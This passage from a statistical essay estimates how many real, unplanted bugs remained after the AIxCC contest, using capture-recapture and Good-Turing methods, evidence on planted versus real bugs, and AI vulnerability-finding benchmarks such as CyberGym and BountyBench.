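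With 6,000 planted bugs instead of 63, the organisers would know s/S, and therefore N × k, almost exactly, but they still couldn't separate N from k. To do that, they would need evidence about k from elsewhere, or a method that doesn't use planted bugs.

### Counting bugs by overlap

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can't count them all either. They catch some, tag them and let them go, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch carries tags, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning in symbols. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and n₁₂ in both,

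n₁ / N ≈ n₁₂ / n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, the simplest capture–recapture method. In software, two searchers examine the same program independently, and the bugs found by the first serve as the tagged fish. Error seeding is a special case in which the planted bugs are the tagged fish. The formula then estimates the total number of bugs, planted and real, as S × (s + n) / s. Subtracting the S planted bugs leaves an estimate of n × S / s real bugs.

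The method needs only three totals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists them as the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. The calculation doesn't depend on which defects they were or where they were, so a contest organiser could publish the totals without revealing a flaw that maintainers have yet to fix.

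FuzzingBrain has published something close to this for its own system. Of its six unplanted bugs, it found two alone and shared four with other teams. If both solo finds are among the 25 that Zhang and colleagues count, the other six teams found 23. Treating those teams as one searcher gives

N ≈ 6 × 23 / 4 = 34.5

or nine or ten unplanted bugs that nobody found. The estimate is fragile, though. If FuzzingBrain had shared five of its finds, the total would be 29, and if it had shared three, it would be 44.

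More searchers make the result steadier. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate in software inspections. With seven, we look for the N at which the expected number of distinct finds equals the actual number:

25 = N × [1 − (1 − n₁/N) × (1 − n₂/N) × … × (1 − n₇/N)]

Each bracket is the chance that one system misses a given bug, and the product of the brackets is the chance that all seven miss it. The seven systems found 10, 10, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 1 unplanted bugs, for a total of 49 finds covering 25 distinct bugs. Solving the equation gives N ≈ 29.

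Error seeding also gave 29, so two methods with different assumptions agree to within one bug. Testing the overlap method on bugs whose number is known makes this agreement less reassuring.

### A trial on the planted bugs

The same equation underestimates the number of planted bugs when that number is estimated from the teams' finds alone. In the table above, six systems found 33, 31, 27, 22, 21 and 20 planted bugs, and together they found 54 distinct ones. From these counts, the equation gives a total of about 55, which implies that one planted bug was still hidden, but nine were.

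The method fails here because it treats every bug as equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs, which each of two searchers finds with a probability of 90%, and 80 hard ones, which each finds with a probability of 10%. Each searcher will find about 18 easy bugs and 8 hard ones, or 26 in all. They will have about 16 easy bugs and one hard one in common. Lincoln–Petersen gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, when the true number is 100. The estimate is too low because both searchers find most of the easy bugs, and the large overlap makes it look as if few bugs remain.

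In general, when two searchers have the same chance of finding any given bug but that chance varies from bug to bug, the estimate tends towards

N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean. With no variation, c is 0 and the estimate is right. In the example, c² is about 1.5, which cuts the estimate to two-fifths of the truth. Bugs that no searcher can reach, such as those in code without a harness, leave no trace in the overlap at all.

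Shared tools have a similar effect. Suppose two searchers each find 10 of a program's 40 bugs. If they work independently, they will have two or three in common, and the estimate will be about right. If both run the same fuzzer from the same starting inputs, they might share eight, and the estimate drops to 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5, instead of 40.

All seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel on the same supplied harnesses. Five began with test inputs collected in advance, largely from the same public databases, and every team paid for models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing alone to trigger bugs, while FuzzingBrain put most of its effort into language models and found five of its six unplanted bugs in Java. Such specialisation reduces the overlap between teams' findings, which raises the estimate. But in the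 trial on planted bugs, with the same teams and harnesses, the estimate was too low, so the estimate of 29 for unplanted bugs is probably too low as well.

### Making use of the bugs that only one searcher found

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator for cases where some individuals are harder to catch than others. Let D be the number of distinct bugs found, f₁ the number that exactly one searcher found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

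N ≈ D + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Searchers find easy bugs repeatedly, so those bugs are of little use in estimating how many remain. A bug that only one searcher found was nearly missed, so if there are many such bugs, searchers probably missed others like them entirely.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies estimators of this family to tests by large groups of outside workers, so that managers can tell when further testing is no longer worth paying for. The paper treats each batch of reports as one catch. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 distinct bugs, of which seven appear in only one batch and two in exactly two. The paper's estimator, which also allows for differences between batches, predicts 24 bugs in total. Chao's simpler formula gives 12 + 49/4, which is also about 24. By either estimate, about half the bugs would still be undiscovered.

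For the AIxCC final, the estimate depends heavily on how the 49 finds divide among the 25 bugs. Two invented divisions that fit those totals show how much it can vary. If 10 of the bugs were each found by only one team and 8 by exactly two, Chao's formula gives a total of 31 bugs. If those counts were 12 and 5, it gives 39. Both results are best read as lower limits, because the formula estimates the number of unfound bugs from those that only one or two teams found, which can't show how many others were far beyond every team's reach.

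Overlap between the systems' finds provides information that error seeding can't. Suppose the transfer ratio was 0.1 and the contest code contained 292 unplanted bugs, all equally hard to find. Seven independent systems with 49 finds between them would rarely have hit the same bug twice, and would have found about 46 distinct bugs. The actual systems found 25, so the code did not contain 292 equally hard bugs that the systems searched for independently. It could still contain 30 bugs within the systems' reach and 260 beyond it, and someone who runs the same systems again should expect to find few of the 260. The large total matters more to someone with a different kind of tool, or to a defender worried about an attacker who has one.

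### The chance that the next input finds something new

In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme asks how likely fuzzing is to find anything new if it continues, instead of trying to count what remains. He treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each generated input is one observation, and a species is any type of behaviour the tester wants to distinguish, such as a path through the program or a distinct crash. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet observed.

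An estimate of this probability goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher and to his colleague I. J. Good. In the simplest model, where each input belongs to exactly one species, the Good–Turing estimate after n inputs is

U(n) = f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has shown. Any of the n inputs, had it come after all the others, would have been a discovery if none of them had shown its species. This is true of f₁ inputs, so f₁/n is the probability that an input drawn at random from the campaign would have been new, and the next input should be new with about the same probability.

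Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and ten paths have each appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is then 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000.

The Good–Turing estimate can be used to bound the probability of an error even if the fuzzer hasn't found one. An input that triggers the first error would belong to a new species, so the chance of an error can't exceed the chance of any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error. Böhme calls this residual risk. It can be calculated even after a week of fuzzing that finds no errors, while the other methods in this section need at least one find.

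The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of inputs, n. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n. For a million inputs, this guarantees a typical error of less than 1 in 1,000, which is of little use when the estimate itself is 1 in 100,000. The paper adds that the estimator is much more accurate in practice than this bound guarantees. Even so, a count of ten singletons could easily have been seven or thirteen.

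The same framework can predict what a longer campaign would find. With m further inputs, and f₀ standing for Chao's estimate of the number of unseen species, f₁² / (2 × f₂), the expected number of new species is

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

Suppose five paths in the example appeared exactly twice. Then f₀ is 100/10, or 10. A second million inputs should reveal about 6 new paths. Multiplying the current discovery probability by a million gives 10, which is too high because the probability falls as the easier paths are found.

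These estimates apply only to inputs from one particular generator, and ordinary users don't feed random data to a program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues that the number of remaining defects is the wrong thing to estimate, because turning it into a risk for users requires knowing how people use the software in the field, which is hard to estimate. The paper favors methods that bound the chance of encountering an undiscovered defect, as Good–Turing does, but notes that they have entered software testing only through fuzzing, where a machine picks the inputs.

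For security the gap is even wider, because an attacker looks for the rare input on purpose. If 1 in 100,000 inputs causes a failure, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would on average need less than two minutes to find one. An attacker can also read the code and work out which input is needed, without any sampling.

Six of the seven AIxCC systems used language models to write inputs for their fuzzers, and five had agents that read the code and built an input for a specific suspected bug. Neither kind of input is a random draw from a fixed distribution, so a Good–Turing estimate based on them would have no clear meaning. The estimate can still describe the part of a system that is plain fuzzing, although modern fuzzers also use earlier inputs to choose new ones, so the assumption of a fixed distribution holds only approximately.

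### What the next bug costs

Software engineers have also tried to estimate the number of remaining bugs from the history of finds. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the cumulative number of failures. The curve rises steeply, then flattens toward a ceiling, which is the estimated total. The 2026 paper gives the Goel–Okumoto model as the classic example.

The number of bugs that fuzzing finds may keep rising with no clear limit. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied how discoveries grow with computing power, and they describe the computing power needed to find new vulnerabilities as growing exponentially. Twice as many machines will find the same known bugs in about half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, a tester has to multiply the number of machines again for each fixed number of additional bugs.

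A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has five bugs that one input in a million triggers, five that one in ten million triggers, five that one in a hundred million triggers, and so on. Ten million inputs will find nearly all of the first five and most of the next. After that, each tenfold increase in inputs finds about five more bugs. As new finds become rare, the tester may conclude that the program is nearly free of bugs, even though there are just as many bugs at the next lower trigger rate.

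If real programs are like this, we can't usefully estimate how many bugs remain without specifying a budget for finding them. The three to five hidden bugs estimated by error seeding would then be, at best, the number that the same seven systems could still have found with somewhat more time and fewer crashed machines.

The exponential rule applies to running more of the same search, however, and a different kind of search may not follow it. In Firefox, the number of fixes rose from 22 to 271 with a new model. Plotting the earlier finds against computing power would have given a forecaster no reason to expect that increase.

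## How planted bugs differ from real ones

The contest data can't separate the number of real bugs from the transfer ratio, so evidence about the ratio has to come from elsewhere. One good source is how people plant bugs, because the method determines where the bugs sit in a program and which inputs trigger them.

### How bugs get into a program

LAVA, a bug-planting tool from 2016, runs a program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It looks for bytes that *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) describes as dead (they influence few of the program's decisions), uncomplicated (they reach later code almost unchanged) and available (they are still in memory where LAVA will plant the bug). LAVA adds a few lines of code that save four such bytes and later compare them with a fixed number. If they match, the program accesses memory it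 shouldn't and crashes. LAVA then confirms that a file with the matching bytes causes a crash and that ordinary files don't.

Four random bytes match a given number about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the trigger is as rare as LAVA's designers wanted. But all the early bugs have the same form, a comparison between unused input and a constant. Later versions of LAVA use three saved values and require, for example, that the product of two minus the third equals a constant. Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest, got most of its planted bugs from LAVA.

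*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) presents a different tool, Bug-Injector, which works from templates of known mistakes. A template contains a few lines of faulty code, blanks for the variable names, and a condition that makes the code fail. In one template, the code copies data to a memory address, and the condition is that the address is empty. Bug-Injector runs the host program's tests, records the variables' values at every statement, and searches for a point where one of them meets the condition. It then inserts the faulty code there with that variable's name filled in. The resulting bug depends on values that the original program already computed, perhaps in a distant function.

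Zhang and colleagues explain that the AIxCC organisers wrote most of their bugs by hand, instead of reusing the past vulnerabilities that inspired them, because the originals might have been in language models' training data. The final's 63 bugs cover 34 types of weakness, including memory errors, command injection, and path traversal, in which a program opens files outside its permitted folder. Early LAVA bugs, by contrast, were all memory errors.

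### 828 planted bugs and no real ones

Bundt and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of planted and real bugs. All five authors had worked on LAVA or Rode0day, so they had little reason to make planted bugs look bad. They tested eight fuzzers on 16 targets from Rode0day and the four programs of LAVA-M, a collection that fuzzing papers often use. Runs lasted from 1 to 28 days and used 733,000 CPU-hours in total.

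Across all experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the Rode0day targets, or 85%. Most of the misses were in one target, a JPEG decoder, where the fuzzers found one of 97 bugs. Those bugs came from an experimental mode that doesn't check whether any input can trigger them. Without that target, the fuzzers found 827 of 881, or 94%.

A small change in set-up could greatly change how many planted bugs a fuzzer found. In day-long runs, the widely used fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs, or 1.7%, close to the 2% that existing tools had found in LAVA's original tests. When the researchers gave AFL a list of constants extracted from the compiled program, it found 655, or 76%. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ slightly from the ones it prints.) The constants included the numbers that LAVA's triggers check for, so AFL could paste those numbers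 into its inputs instead of guessing them.

Lists of useful tokens are a normal part of fuzzing and help with real file formats, but most of this 44-fold gain came from the way LAVA builds its triggers. A forecaster who saw only the two percentages might conclude that AFL had become far better at finding bugs in general. Bundt and colleagues add that most fuzzing papers don't say whether they used such a list.

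The triggers with three values were only somewhat harder. Several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1, which again reduces the equation to a comparison with a constant. The typical bug took about a minute to find in the easier LAVA-M programs and about three hours in the harder Rode0day targets.

The targets also contained real bugs, because the contest used slightly outdated versions of real programs. Public reports describe at least 50 bugs in three of them: 4 in file (which identifies file types), 18 in SQLite (a database), and 28 in tcpdump (which analyses network traffic). No fuzzer found any of these 50 bugs in any experiment.

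### What zero out of 50 allows

A tool that finds none of 50 bugs could still have a detection rate above zero. If the rate is p and the n bugs are independent, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 50 bugs, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound of 6%. The same fuzzers found 85% of the planted bugs, so the transfer ratio would be no higher than about 0.07.

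This limit is too strict, because the test setup made many of the 50 bugs hard or impossible to detect. Most of them cause a visible crash only when a memory checker is running, and the researchers had left the checker off because LAVA's bugs crash without it. Bundt and colleagues also found that 17 tcpdump bugs need command-line options that the contest didn't use, so no input could have reached them. Excluding those 17 raises the limit to 9%. Nobody has published how many of the other 33 would have caused a visible crash without the checker, so the last row of the table is only an illustration.

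| Real bugs the fuzzers could have found | Highest detection rate | Highest transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 33 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.31 |

The limits should be looser still, since the bugs come from only three programs and aren't independent. Improved versions of two of the fuzzers have also done better than zero. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues mention, they found three of the four bugs in `file`, though never more than one in a day-long run.

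However, the 50 bugs are probably easier to find than real bugs in those programs overall, because the list includes only bugs that somebody found and reported. Other academic fuzzers had found the ones in SQLite and file, for instance.

### Distance from the main path

Bundt and colleagues attribute much of the gap to where the bugs are. A fuzzer starts by running the program on a sample input, which immediately reaches some of the code, and small changes to the input soon reach a little more. They define the "main path" as the edges, or jumps between blocks of code, that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one edge away from the main path.

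LAVA can add bugs only to code that its sample input runs, and fuzzers often start from similar inputs. In the `file` utility, all 72 planted bugs were within one edge of the main path, and the fuzzers found all of them. In SQLite, some were up to about 200 edges away, and the fuzzers found only 24 of 56.

Real bugs tend to be harder to reach than planted ones. For each of the two real bugs examined in the `file` utility, neither of which needed the memory checker, the shortest route went through at least two functions off the main path. In SQLite, inputs known to trigger 14 of the real bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers had never reached 3,507 of them (34%).

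Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In the file utility, the fuzzers missed only 13 of the 1,831 blocks involved and still triggered none of the real bugs. The last few blocks were behind text comparisons that the fuzzers couldn't satisfy.

The gap between detection rates for planted and real bugs probably also depends on the computing budget. Bundt and colleagues argue that the computing needed to find bugs close to the main path grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas the computing needed to reach new code grows exponentially. If so, a tenfold larger budget would raise the detection rate for planted bugs much more than for real bugs far from that path, at least until nearly all the planted bugs had been found. A transfer ratio measured on a one-day budget might not hold for a month-long scan.

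Bug-Injector has a milder form of the same bias. It chooses at random among the recorded moments that fit a template, so code that the tests run often is likely to get more bugs. Someone planting bugs by hand can choose code that rarely runs and work out an input that reaches it. In AIxCC, that code still had to be reachable through a supplied harness.

### How hard the AIxCC bugs were

In the fuzzing study, hand-planted bugs seemed about as hard to find as those from the improved LAVA, but the comparison used only four hand-planted bugs, all in a 682-line program that evaluates mathematical expressions.

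Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. After the contest, they ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without any language model, on the 63 bugs from the final and found 34 of them (54%). The conditions favoured the fuzzer. It ran only on harnesses known to lead to a bug, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours each, and the researchers combined the results of three runs. The test took 8,906 CPU-hours. A longer run or better starting inputs might have found more.

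Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons. Java programs often expect highly structured input, such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java bugs make the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle such bugs poorly. The default starting inputs were also worse for the Java projects than for the C ones.

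Many of the C bugs were deliberately easy. The organisers' notes show that they planted 21 of the 63 bugs, those in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Fuzzing could find most of these. The contest awards up to three times as many points for a patch as for a proof, so including easy bugs makes sense, but they raise the detection rate.

A few planted bugs don't resemble developers' mistakes. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. At least three of the AIxCC bugs, in curl, systemd and Commons Compress, were backdoors in this style. They were marked with the word "flag", and the correct fix was to delete them. A fourth, in Apache POI, was a disguised backdoor that crashed the Java runtime. Real attackers sometimes hide backdoors in software, but a company estimating how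 many accidental bugs it has should give these four little weight.

The seven systems together found 32 of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing could find (94%) and 22 of the 29 it could not (76%). According to Zhang and colleagues, six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 of those 29 harder bugs (24% to 55%). If the target code has already been through years of fuzzing, that range is a better starting point than a system's rate on all 63 bugs, because most of the easy bugs in that code are gone.

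### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

Even perfectly realistic planted bugs would differ from the real ones in old code, because nobody has searched for the planted ones before. After developers have spent years finding and fixing bugs, the ones that remain are those their tools tend to miss, which is a form of survivorship bias.

Suppose a program starts with 50 easy and 50 hard accidental bugs. Years of fuzzing remove 98% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which leaves 1 easy bug and 45 hard ones. Contest organisers then plant new bugs like the original hundred, half easy and half hard. A new system that finds 80% of easy bugs and 10% of hard ones will find 45% of the planted bugs, but only about 5 of the 46 surviving bugs, or 12%. The transfer ratio is about 0.26, even though every planted bug is realistic.

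If the system instead works differently from the old fuzzers and finds 50% of the hard bugs, it will find 65% of the planted bugs and 51% of the survivors, for a ratio of 0.78. The transfer ratio therefore depends on how much the new system resembles the tools that have already searched the code. The jump in Firefox fixes from 22 to 271 is what we might expect when a system can find many of the bugs that earlier tools missed.

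The unplanted bugs in the AIxCC final fit this account fairly well. Of the 18 that DARPA announced, 6 were in C and 12 in Java, but the contest repositories had about 8.4 million lines of C and 1.2 million lines of Java. That is one bug per 1.4 million lines of C and one per 100,000 lines of Java, a 14-fold difference. Plain fuzzing works much better on C, so it had probably removed more of the C bugs before the contest began.

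The difference may have other explanations. Wireshark makes up more than half of the C code, although the difference is still about sixfold when its lines are excluded. Some of the Java finds were exceptions that maintainers don't regard as security problems. The organisers also had to add some of the projects to OSS-Fuzz themselves, so not all of the contest code was old and well tested, and those projects may still have contained easy bugs.

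The transfer ratio depends on the age of the code being searched. A company that scans each change before release is looking for bugs as new as planted ones, so its ratio should be higher than that of someone searching a library that OSS-Fuzz has tested for eight years.

### Static analysers and learned detectors

Older kinds of tools had similar trouble outside the examples built for them. Kashyap and colleagues took 16 small example bugs from the documentation and tests of two static analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, and confirmed that at least one of the tools caught each bug. They then used Bug-Injector to put copies into the search tool grep and the web server nginx. Of the 591 copies, Clang's analyser found 72% in its faster mode and 64% in its more thorough default mode, while Infer found 46%. The bugs were essentially the same as in the small examples, but the code around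 them was more complicated.

Detection rates also depended heavily on the host program. Infer found 50% of the bugs based on its own examples when they were in grep, but only 18% when they were in nginx. Clang's analyser, in its default mode, did the opposite on the same bugs, finding 37% in grep and 69% in nginx. The nginx figures are rough because they come from just 39 copies, but results from one program could not have been used to predict results from the other.

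Kashyap and colleagues also ran both analysers on 69 versions of the program file, each with one LAVA bug, and neither found any of the bugs. Fuzzers with the right set-up find most LAVA bugs, so a low score on these bugs may only mean that a tool works differently from a fuzzer. The researchers point out that test designers can raise or lower a tool's score by choosing which types of bugs to include, and nobody knows the right mix because nobody knows how common each type is in real code.

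In *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers on models trained to judge whether code is vulnerable. Four of the eight datasets those papers used most contain artificial examples, many from a NIST collection. One of the four, VulDeePecker, covers only two types of vulnerability. Ristea and colleagues warn that artificial examples lack the complexity of real vulnerabilities.

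Many researchers switched to datasets of functions from real projects, but these functions were often mislabelled. Dataset builders usually took a commit that fixed a security problem and labelled every function it changed as vulnerable, including functions the developer had only tidied up. When other researchers checked samples by hand, they found that 20% to 71% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Two groups that checked the same popular dataset, Devign, found error rates of 20% and 50%, so even experts disagree about what counts as vulnerable. The datasets also contained many duplicates, and detectors scored lower once researchers removed them.

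In 63% of the papers, the detector judged each function by itself. But one expert review found that real vulnerabilities overwhelmingly depend on context outside the function, such as the values other parts of the program pass to it. A detector that scores well without that context may be relying on superficial clues, such as a project's coding style. Newer datasets pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which should make such clues less useful.

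Ristea and colleagues found no clear upward trend in learned detectors' scores on any of the three most popular datasets, even though the field moved from small neural networks to large language models over those years. They caution that the scores are hard to compare because papers prepare the data differently. Whether the detectors haven't steadily improved or the scores just aren't comparable, these scores don't help much in predicting how a learned detector will do on real code.

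### The case for the contest's bugs

The worst of these results shouldn't be applied directly to AIxCC, because its bugs were more realistic than LAVA's. People wrote them after studying real vulnerabilities, and no single trick like the list of constants would expose most of them. The organisers evidently didn't restrict themselves to easy targets either, since the baseline fuzzing and all seven systems missed the same seven bugs.

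Every AIxCC finalist proved at least one real, unplanted bug, even Lacrosse, whose system broke down early. The transfer ratio for AIxCC therefore cannot be zero. The eight fuzzers in the older study found no unplanted bugs in 733,000 CPU-hours, but they lacked the memory checker that the contest systems had.

Systems that did well on planted bugs also did well on unplanted ones. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug proved the most planted bugs, 33 and 31, and the most unplanted bugs, 10 each. For every team except Lacrosse, the number of unplanted bugs found was between 26% and 40% of the number of planted ones, a narrow range for such small counts. This suggests that the contest ranked the systems roughly correctly by their ability to find real bugs, even if their detection rates on planted bugs don't carry over to real ones. But some of the agreement must come from outages, because a system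 that stops running finds fewer bugs of both kinds.

Bundt and colleagues found LAVA's planted bugs much easier to detect than real ones. They still recommend improving planted bugs instead of giving them up, because such bugs are useful for comparing fuzzers.

### What transfer ratios the evidence allows

No study has measured a transfer ratio for a system like those in AIxCC. The closest estimate is the upper limit of about 0.8 from the teams' own finds, which assumes that the 25 unplanted bugs they found were the only ones in the contest code. If there were 50, the ratio would be 0.4. A ratio of 0.1 would mean about 195 unplanted bugs, or eight per repository, which is plausible for projects that average 400,000 lines of code.

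The evidence allows a ratio anywhere from just above zero to 0.8 for the contest's own code, and 0.1 to 0.8 is a reasonable working range. A ratio below 0.1 would fit better if a typical repository contains many more than eight unplanted bugs. For LAVA bugs and the fuzzers of that period, the ratio was probably under 0.1 and almost certainly under about 0.3. That result doesn't transfer directly to AIxCC, but it shows that very low ratios can occur in well-tested programs.

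The history of the target code is the best guide to where the ratio falls within the working range. The ratio should be near the bottom for a C library that similar tools have fuzzed for years, and higher for new or little-tested code. It could exceed 1 in badly neglected software, because such code may be full of easy bugs, while contest organisers deliberately include some very hard ones. This is a judgement based on the survivorship argument, since nobody has measured the ratio separately for old and new code.

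If a single system found 40% of the planted bugs, the working range implies that it would find 4% to 32% of the unplanted ones. In a project with 50 unplanted bugs, that is 2 to 16 bugs.

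## Past real vulnerabilities as a test between contest and deployment

The working range for the transfer ratio, 0.1 to 0.8, is too wide for most forecasts. Old vulnerabilities can help narrow it because they are real and their locations are already known. In a backtest, an evaluator gives the system a copy of a program from before a known vulnerability was fixed and checks whether the system finds the flaw.

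### Three benchmarks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities, all found by OSS-Fuzz, from 188 projects, nearly all of them in C or C++. It tests agents, which are language models that can run commands and tools in a loop. In the main task, an agent gets the unrepaired source code and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the unrepaired code but not the repaired code. An easier version of the task adds a crash report, and the easiest also includes the repair. The hardest version leaves out the description, so the agent has to search the code unguided.

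At launch, the best score on the main task was 22.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of 300 bugs. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. The post adds that several companies now claim more than 90%, and that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the fix.

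*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who analysed AIxCC) used 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485 and covered 25 systems, many of them web applications. Each bounty has three tasks. In Detect, the agent has to find and demonstrate a vulnerability without being told about any. In Exploit, it gets the full bounty report and has to attack the reported flaw, and in Patch it has to repair that flaw. With up to three attempts per task, the best of eight agents scored 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch.

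The third benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), has 40 vulnerabilities rated critical, all in open-source web applications. Each is a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An agent succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as the administrator. In one setting the agent receives the public description of the flaw, and in the other it does not.

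Reports of CVE-Bench's launch scores conflict. The paper's results section gives 13% without a description of the vulnerability and 25% with one, but its introduction gives 13% with one. Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the paper, put the figures at about 10% and 15% in a talk also titled *CVE-Bench* (2025). *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 10.0% and 12.5%, or four and five of the 40 tasks. These are close to Kang's figures, and the 12.5% fits the paper's introduction. For February 2026, *CyberEvolver* lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but on the original version of the benchmark. Later versions fixed flaws in how the benchmark judged success, so some of the rise may not be real.

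### What a hint is worth

Comparing the tasks with and without a description shows how much of a score depends on being told what to look for.

| Benchmark and agent | Full description | No description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| BountyBench, all eight agents | 46.9% | 4.1% | 11.5 |
| BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 5.0% | 13.5 |
| BountyBench, Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 3.8 |
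| BountyBench, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 0% | none |
| CVE-Bench, best agents | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.3 |

On BountyBench, the eight agents together succeeded in 150 of 320 Exploit tasks but only 13 of 320 Detect tasks. The GPT-4.1 agent exploited more than half of the flaws when given the report, but found none without it. Codex with o3 was the best at finding flaws, but three other agents were better at exploiting them. An agent's score on bugs described to it therefore doesn't measure how often it finds bugs on its own, and may not even rank agents correctly by how well they search.

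The ratio is low for CVE-Bench because an agent without a description can attack any flaw it finds. AutoGPT, one of the three agents tested, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that AutoGPT sometimes succeeded by exploiting an easier bug than the listed one.

A partial hint can also help a lot. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told the agents only the general class of weakness, the total value of the bounties they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Both totals count a bounty once for each agent that detected it. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so a user with enough money could run the agent once for each class without being given a hint. AIxCC's delta scans also gave a partial hint by pointing to a code change.

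Even in tasks without a description, the agent can assume that the code contains a bug, and in CyberGym it also gets a program that the bug is known to crash. A company that scans its own code has neither advantage. Only tests on code with no known flaw can show what a system does when there may be nothing to find.

Unguided search has improved since these launch scores. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 projects, again taken from OSS-Fuzz. The agents got no description and had to find a bug, prove it and repair it. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table, $10.

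| Model | Found and repaired some bug | Repair also fixed the listed bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending cap | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4's 65.9% is its chance of finding at least one bug in a program that may contain many, not its detection rate for individual bugs. If a program has 20 bugs and a system's detection rate is 5%, the system will find at least one of them 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the time.

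The 22.2% figure is closer to a detection rate, but it is probably too low. A run can succeed by finding a single bug, so an agent that repairs a different bug first may never look for the listed one. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many bugs as they can, which would fix this. The figure also leaves out cases where the agent found the listed bug but failed to repair it, though these can't be common for GPT-5.4, which repaired nearly every bug it could prove.

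### Whether the model has already read the answer

A language model may have been trained on the bug report for an old vulnerability. This problem, known as contamination, mostly doesn't affect new planted bugs, which is why AIxCC's organisers made most of their bugs by hand. A model trained on the repaired code may also recognise that the old version lacks a check, even if its training data included nothing about the vulnerability. AIxCC banned entrants from comparing the contest code with the public code, but that rule can't stop a model from using code it memorised in training.

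The usual test for memorization compares a model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, it is probably remembering some of them. Two of the benchmarks include this comparison for six models.

| Model | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym, with description* | | |
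| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |
| *CyberGym-E2E, no description* | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no spending cap | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memory has little effect on the scores. That looks right for most of the models. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each did about 40% worse on the newer bugs, and the samples are too small to dismiss this as chance. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 142 newer bugs (95% Wilson interval 3% to 11%). That interval includes its rate on the older bugs, but also rates less than half that.

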